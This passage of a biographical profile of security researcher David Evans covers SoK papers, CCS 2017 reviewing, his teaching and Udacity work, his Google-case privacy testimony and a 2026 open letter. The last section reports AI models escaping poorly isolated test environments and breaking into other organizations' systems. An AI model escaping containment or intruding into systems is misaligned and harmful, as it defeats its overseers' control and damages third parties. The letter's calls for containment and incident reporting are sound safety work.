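| USENIX Security Symposium | 2024 | 8 |
| Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | 2026 | – |

That makes 33 papers at five conferences in 2024. *SoK Papers in NDSS* lists four papers in 2026, but Evans counts only those with "SoK:" in the title, which NDSS does not require. *SoK Papers in IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists 87 papers at the original symposium from 2010 through 2025. The number did not grow steadily, as there were seven in 2012 and only two in 2018. The format has also spread beyond security. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers*, the systems research journal JSys asks authors for insights that a reader could not get from reading the individual papers.

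Judging by the numbers, authors want to write SoK papers and committees think them worth publishing, so the missing venue now exists. The papers were meant to stop researchers from overlooking earlier work, but no published study seems to have tested whether they have made this less likely. The need for such papers has probably grown, since Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Four decades of security and privacy research*, sorted more than 13,000 papers by subject and found that the field had grown from five topics in the 1980s to 100.

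A 2017 SoK paper by Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot gives some reason for doubt. They reviewed efforts to make security more scientific and found that security researchers still made little use of practices on which other sciences agree, and that a pattern of methodological errors continued. They were judging the workshop's wider ambition, not SoK papers in particular. But Evans and Vigna had left the main incentive unchanged. Research papers still had to be novel, and they filled 26 of the 31 places in 2010.

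### ACM CCS 2017

In 2017 Evans was program co-chair of the other leading conference, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), with Tal Malkin of Columbia University and Dongyan Xu of Purdue University. Xu had served on the 2010 committee for Evans and Vigna. CCS had received 317 submissions in 2009. By 2017 it received more than two and a half times as many, and Evans, Malkin and Xu (2017), in *CCS 2017 Program Chairs' Welcome*, showed the audience in Dallas how the committee had dealt with them in 75 days:

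1. Authors submitted 842 papers by May 19. The chairs removed six for duplicate submission, ethical problems or flagrant breaches of the rules, leaving 836.
2. Two committee members reviewed each paper. If both were negative and gave substantive reasons, the paper went no further. This left 518.
3. The remaining papers each got another review, after which 329 were still viable.
4. From July 7 to 11, authors could read the reviews and send a short response. The responses revived 17 papers, bringing the total to 346.
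5. Reviewers discussed 322 papers online, each with at least four reviews. They wrote more than 6,000 comments.
6. On August 2 the committee made its final decisions. It accepted 151 papers, or 18 percent of the 836, including two of the 17 that the responses had revived.

Each member had 25 days to review 10 to 12 papers in the opening round, which implies a committee of roughly 150 people.

Author responses seldom changed the outcome for papers that reviewers had already set aside. There were 507 such papers by July, and responses revived 17 of them, about 3 percent. Two of the 17 were accepted, about 12 percent, compared with 149 of the 329 papers that were viable before the responses, or 45 percent.

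These figures don't measure the effect of responses on the 329 papers still in contention, where it may have been larger. A good answer to a reviewer's objection could have turned a narrow rejection into an acceptance, or a poor one the reverse, but the count of revived papers would not include either change. To measure the effect, the chairs would have needed the reviewers' scores before and after the responses, and ideally a comparable set of papers whose authors could not respond.

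Evans and his co-chairs made fun of reading too much into such statistics. Their slides ended with an "easy" way to get into the next CCS: move to the Czech Republic, recruit 13 co-authors from four countries, and submit four papers that combine user studies, metrics and web security. The advice was based on the data. For example, the only paper with 13 authors had been accepted, as had both papers with Czech authors. Myers and Evans had made the same point seriously in 2009, when they noted that most differences in acceptance rates between groups of authors were not statistically significant.

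The chairs also tried to improve the talks. In the call for papers (ACM CCS, 2017), they told presenters to expect an online practice session about three weeks before the conference, an idea they took from USENIX Enigma, another security conference. Recent changes in US immigration practices had made travel to Dallas difficult for some authors, so the organizers let them present electronically or send someone else to speak.

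A new Real-World Impact Award recognized papers with substantial immediate effects. Evans (2017) announced two winners in *Awards*. One paper described an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, and the other described a practical way to break widely used RSA encryption keys. The IEEE symposium already had a similar prize for the paper most likely to immediately improve the security of existing systems. In 2010, that prize went to *Chip and PIN is Broken*, which described an attack on bank cards.

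Jack Doerner, who had worked with Evans as an undergraduate, shared one of the five best-paper awards with abhi shelat for a paper on secure computation. The conference's rules barred program co-chairs from submitting papers. A co-chair with a close professional tie to an author had to leave that paper to the other chairs.

The last change came during the conference. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the CCS proceedings, offered access to them through a service called OpenTOC. On November 1 Evans wrote on the program chairs' blog that the ACM had failed "to provide adequate access" this way. He did not explain what had gone wrong. He posted all the papers on the conference's website, where anyone could download them for free. ACM CCS's *Accepted Papers* (2017) links to all 151.

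## Teaching, court testimony and public statements on AI

Evans believes that public universities have a mission to provide open education. He puts his course materials online for anyone to use, much as he did with the CCS papers.

His introductory course at Virginia, cs1120, grew into a textbook, *Introduction to Computing*, which he wrote between 2007 and 2012 and gives away under a Creative Commons license. Both are subtitled "Explorations in Language, Logic, and Machines". In the first chapter, Evans places computing among the liberal arts and connects it with all seven traditional ones, three of language (grammar, rhetoric and logic) and four of number (arithmetic, geometry, music and astronomy).

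Evans made a practical case for learning to program in USA Today in June 2012, in remarks reposted by a University of Virginia blog. Without some knowledge of programming, he said, "much of the world will increasingly seem like magic". Steve Jobs had compared computers to bicycles for the mind, but Evans thought they had become more like enormous spaceships, which people who cannot program may ride as long as they are willing to go where the pilot wants.

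Evans was also the founding director of Virginia's Interdisciplinary Major in Computer Science, now the university's BA in computer science. According to an earlier profile, *David Evans*, the major became the largest taught by the Engineering School. The introductory course also brought students into his research. Jonathan Burket joined the Security Research Group from cs1120 in his first year, worked on web security, and graduated in 2013 with a BA and highest distinction.

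Evans won the Engineering School's Harold Morton Jr. teaching award for 2003–4, an All-University Teaching Award in 2008, and the Outstanding Faculty Award from the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia in 2009.

He has since published two more free books. *Dori-Mic and the Universal Machine!* (2014) introduces children to combinatorics and computability, the study of what computers can compute. In 2018 he published a textbook on secure computation with Vladimir Kolesnikov and Mike Rosulek. The publisher charged $260 for the electronic version, but he and his coauthors kept the copyright and the right to post a free one, according to the University of Virginia's *ISMR 2019*.

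### Udacity

In November 2011 Evans received an unexpected email from a five-person company that had no name yet. Its founders, who included Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, had just run a very popular free online class on artificial intelligence and wanted an introductory computing course to follow it. Evans took leave from Virginia, became the company's vice president of education, and suggested the name Udacity when a colleague reached "audacity" while reading through the dictionary.

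Evans described the work in *CS101: One Year Later*, a post on Udacity's blog in February 2013. He and Thrun decided to build the course around one project, a search engine. Its first part would be a web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and collects what it finds. To check that beginners could build one in the programming language Python, Evans wrote a first version at San Francisco airport while waiting for his flight home.

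Evans expected to open the course in August 2012, but when he came back to California in January, he learned it had to start in February. He recorded most of it in the basement of Thrun's guest house, where a sign upstairs asked people not to flush the toilets during recording. Evans is left-handed, so his arm hid what he was writing, and a video editor had to make his hand partly transparent. Peter Chapman, a student from his research group, wrote the scripts that graded the students' work.

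The first session lasted seven weeks and had deadlines. Several students wrote to ask for extensions. Evans could answer that his mother was taking the course and that he had refused her an extension too. Udacity dropped the deadlines that April and let people start at any time and work at their own pace.

Enrollment was very large, but the published figures cover different courses. *Instruction for masses knocks down campus walls* (eCampus News, 2012) gave an early total for Udacity's first two courses combined, while the other figures are for the search-engine course alone.

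| Date | Students | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | over 90,000 | Udacity's first two courses |
| Spring 2012 | 94,000 | Evans's count of his first group |
| June 2012 | about 30,000 | Prospect magazine's count of people taking the spring session |
| February 2013 | over 265,000 | everyone enrolled so far |
| Evans's current page | over 500,000 | everyone enrolled so far |

Prospect's number is less than a third of Evans's for the same session. The magazine didn't explain its figure, but it may have counted only people who were still taking part. Neither count shows how many finished. According to the earlier profile, the students came from more than 180 countries and ranged in age from six months to 88 years, so these details describe everyone who signed up, whether or not they took part.

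Some students clearly learned a lot. One student in the first session built *DaveDaveFind* for a competition at the end of the course. It extended the crawler from class into a working search engine for Udacity's lectures, forum and course materials, and could take users to the point in a video where the teacher said a particular word. But competition entrants are the most committed students, and some may have known how to program already. Enrollment is good evidence that people wanted a free computing course and that Udacity could deliver one, but very weak evidence about learning. To show what the course taught, Udacity would have needed to test students before and after it, and to count those who left.

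Evans wrote in 2013 that people were "only just at the beginning" of seeing what open education could do, and of learning how to use the online medium well. He found it most gratifying to meet students, some of whom he ran into in cafes and airports. Back at Virginia that May, he suggested in the subtitle of a talk that reports of the death of traditional higher education had "perhaps been slightly exaggerated". He ended the talk by proposing that the university become a leader in online courses.

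His second Udacity course, on applied cryptography, has enrolled over 70,000 people. In the University of Virginia's *Udacity CS101 Resources*, Evans complained that since September 2019 Udacity had redirected the search-engine course's links to an unrelated introduction to Python. The original lectures are still on YouTube, under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy them.

### Courses on AI

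Evans was teaching about AI and society well before ChatGPT. In 2018 he led a seminar on how AI would change humanity, for students with no background in computer science. In spring 2019 Evans, who had stopped studying economics after one introductory class, taught a course on markets and machines with the economist Denis Nekipelov.

Evans's fall 2023 seminar covered the risks and benefits of generative AI. Students did most of the teaching (Evans 2023, *cs6501*). Each week one team led the discussions and another wrote them up for a public blog. *Summary of Semester* lists the topics for all 14 weeks. The students began with how language models work, then studied alignment, which means getting a model to act as its designers intend, and "jailbreaking", which means getting it to ignore its safeguards. Later weeks covered false answers, deepfakes, ways to mark AI-generated text, models that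 act as agents, and possible lessons for AI from the regulation of other dangerous technologies. The university had no general policy on students' use of AI, so Evans wrote his own. He "strongly" encouraged students to use it however they found useful, provided they explained how and remembered that it could mislead them.

In December 2020 Evans and Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at Virginia, published an article on how algorithms were coming into conflict with anti-discrimination law. Their partnership led to a class on AI at the law school in spring 2025, which Evans helped Nachbar teach. The students built their own chatbots. Nachbar told the school's newsletter that he wanted future lawyers to know what was happening "under the hood" so that they would know what to ask when they had a case.

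That fall they opened the course to computer science students as well, and they are teaching it again in fall 2026. According to the University of Virginia's *AILaw Syllabus*, law and computer science students in the 2025 course met together on Friday mornings at the law school. They worked in mixed teams on three short projects and a long one, but were graded separately. Computer science students needed no legal background, and law students did not have to code.

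One of the first readings was "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse", a 1996 article by the judge Frank Easterbrook. Easterbrook argued that cyberspace no more needed its own law than horses did, and that lawyers should instead study general rules and apply them. A course on AI law has to answer the same objection. Most of the early classes paired a legal question with a technical one, such as discrimination with classification, the sorting of people or things into groups by a model. The students then studied fairness, models whose reasoning a person can follow, copyright and privacy. Some assignments required the use of AI, some limited it and some prohibited it. These rules were stricter than the 2023 policy, and they make sense in a course that has to find out what students can do with and without the tools.

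In spring 2026 Evans taught a new course, AI and Humanity, which he expects to repeat in 2027. He remarked that much had changed in AI since his 2018 seminar, "although not so much about humans". *Preliminary Syllabus* lists the planned topics, starting with ones familiar from his research, such as privacy, fairness and robustness, followed by copyright, safety, economic disruption and "cultural diminishment". Students need some programming experience but no background in machine learning, and should be ready to read "a philosophical treatise, legal document, or opinionated blog post". The team project counts for 40 percent of the standard grade.

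### What Evans wrote about AI in 2019

Evans's fullest statement for general readers is his July 9, 2019 essay in Brink News, *AI Systems Are Complex and Fragile*. He argued that AI systems are fragile and that people don't understand well how they fail, and he described four risks.

- **Irrelevant patterns.** A model may learn something that happens to be true of its training data. One that seemed to tell wolves from dogs had really learned to recognize snow, because every training picture with snow in it showed a wolf. A malware detector had learned that PDF files with pages were probably safe, since most malicious ones had none. An attacker can simply add a page.
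- **Adversarial examples.** Researchers had printed patterns on glasses that made face-recognition systems take the wearer for someone else.
- **Bias.** A company trained a system to screen job applicants on the résumés of its current employees, who were mostly men, and the system learned to be biased against women.
- **Leaks.** Membership inference is one danger. A model trained on emails might also repeat a social security number.

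Evans advised organizations to limit their trust in AI systems and to check first whether a simpler method would work as well. He gave the example of a model that people suspected of racial bias, which predicted whether offenders would commit more crimes. Three rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offenses predicted this equally well. His advice is useful when a decision depends on a few recorded facts, but less so for translating a document or recognizing a face, where no short list of rules works nearly as well.

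The essay predates ChatGPT, and Evans was mostly thinking of models that sort things into categories. His group's 2024 results suggest that membership inference, which is part of the fourth risk, is a smaller risk for large language models. His tone about using AI has also changed. In 2019 he warned against "jumping into" deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, while the 2025 law syllabus refers to the "remarkable capabilities" of AI tools and the importance of taking advantage of them. Both include a warning about pitfalls.

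Evans discussed employment in a September 2019 talk at a fundraiser for the Academy of Hope, an adult charter school in Washington. The University of Virginia's *Jobs for Humans, 2029-2059* describes the event, which was about adult education in the age of AI. The other speakers included two experts on work and education and a former Super Bowl winner. Evans lists an "updated and expanded" version of the talk from March 2022 in *David Evans' Talks*, covering the years 2032 to 2062. Each period starts ten years after the talk.

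### Testimony in the Google search case

On April 24, 2025, Evans testified for the US government against Google, his first time in court as an expert witness. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally kept a monopoly in online search, partly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the default. The court was choosing a remedy, and the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and share data about people's searches with competitors, whose results were worse partly because they had fewer searches to learn from.

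Search data is hard to make anonymous because the searches themselves can identify a person. In 2006 AOL released users' searches without their names, and people soon worked out who some of the users were. One protection is a frequency threshold, which releases a query only if enough people have made it. But the threshold removes rare queries, which are the ones a smaller search engine most needs help with. Mehta asked a Microsoft witness that day how to reconcile protecting privacy with helping smaller search engines. The witness replied that the privacy concerns were "not made up".

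Evans testified that Google could make the data anonymous enough and still useful to competitors. He said that Google and the Census Bureau already published data with privacy protections, and that AOL had used none, which he called "very reckless" even by 2006 standards. Evans recommended *Google Case Judge Weighs Rivals' Data Needs Against Privacy* (Koenig, 2025) as the most detailed and accurate account he had seen of the day.

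The Department of Justice posted his courtroom slides. One showed more than a dozen privacy techniques and definitions, to make the point that there were many alternatives to thresholds. In another, he criticized Google's expert, Dr. Culnane, for relying only on thresholds. A third showed how Google already corrects spelling and rewrites queries to find their common meaning, such as "Taylor Swift's birthday". If differently worded queries count as one, more of them will pass a threshold.

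Several of the techniques on the first slide work by adding random noise. Randomized response is the easiest to follow. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever searched for a certain illness:

1. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully.
2. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.
3. About 500 people therefore answer at random, and about 250 of them say yes.
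4. If 400 people say yes in all, about 150 of the 500 truthful answers were yes. The researcher can estimate that 30 percent of the group have searched for the illness.

The estimate is useful, yet nobody can be sure about any one person, because a yes may have come from the coin. A yes is still a clue, because it is three times as likely from someone who has made the search (three-quarters of the time) as from someone who hasn't (a quarter of the time). Differential privacy, the best-known formal definition on the slide, limits this kind of ratio to e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. Here the ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

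In the main exchange of the cross-examination, Colette Connor, a lawyer for Google, suggested that no method could absolutely guarantee that nobody would trace the data to individuals. Evans answered that the right techniques "can give you very strong assurances". Both can be true, since differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn but does not reduce it to nothing. In practice, the risk can be reduced only so far before the data stops being useful, and free text is much harder to protect than a yes-or-no answer.

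Evans acknowledged that he was not recommending any particular safeguards and would leave the choice to a technical committee that the government had proposed. This was the main weakness in his evidence, because without a method the court could not test how private the data would be or how much of it would be left for competitors. He also spoke only about published data, not about protecting data from hackers.

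Evans also criticized his own side, calling the government's definition of personally identifiable information "too narrow". Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo and another government witness, had testified that removing internet addresses and direct identifiers was enough. Evans disagreed and said that Weinberg was "not a privacy expert". The AOL case supports Evans, because the identifying details there were in the searches. Koenig noted that the judge might end up learning from Google's questions how to improve the government's plan.

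In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome but required Google to share some search-index and user-interaction data with qualifying competitors. He also provided for a technical committee to help carry out the judgment. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed the following month. Evans had promised not to share his opinions on the case until after the judgment.

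The European Union was meanwhile working on a similar plan under its Digital Markets Act, with a deadline of July 27, 2026. Unlike the earlier plan, this one had a specific method that researchers could attack. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be* (2026) reported that Google researcher Sergei Vassilvitskii had told the European Commission that a Google team acting as attackers had identified users in less than two hours.

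Google has an obvious interest in that result. The result also concerned only one proposed method, so it does not refute Evans's claim that good enough methods exist. Vassilvitskii also offered the Commission other safeguards that he thought would protect people while still helping competition, which is close to what Evans had told the court. But the episode shows how much Evans had left to the committee, because a regulator can accept that safe sharing is possible and still choose a method that fails.

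### The October 2026 open letter

Evans's name is among the 420 on *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories wrote it after several organizations disclosed that their AI models had got out of poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Some people blame such incidents on models that do not behave as intended, and others on careless security. The signatories think both need work, and they make three requests:

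- Organizations that build, use or test AI models capable of cyberattacks should adopt much stronger containment at once, and should start by keeping these models disconnected from the internet.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for safely giving models more access, and to keep a record of containment failures.
- Organizations must report security incidents involving such failures to that body, which should eventually make them public.

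Evans had worked on containment in his doctoral research on Naccio, which let users specify in advance which actions to forbid. With a capable AI model, it is much harder to know which permitted actions might combine to cause harm, and the signatories say that how much a model is allowed to do should depend on how well people can predict its behavior.

By signing, Evans publicly supported the three requests, but his signature does not show that he drafted any of them or would have chosen the same wording. The letter was broad enough that both AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and cryptographers such as Dan Boneh signed it, so it gives little idea of how Evans would divide money and effort between making models behave predictably and building stronger barriers around them.
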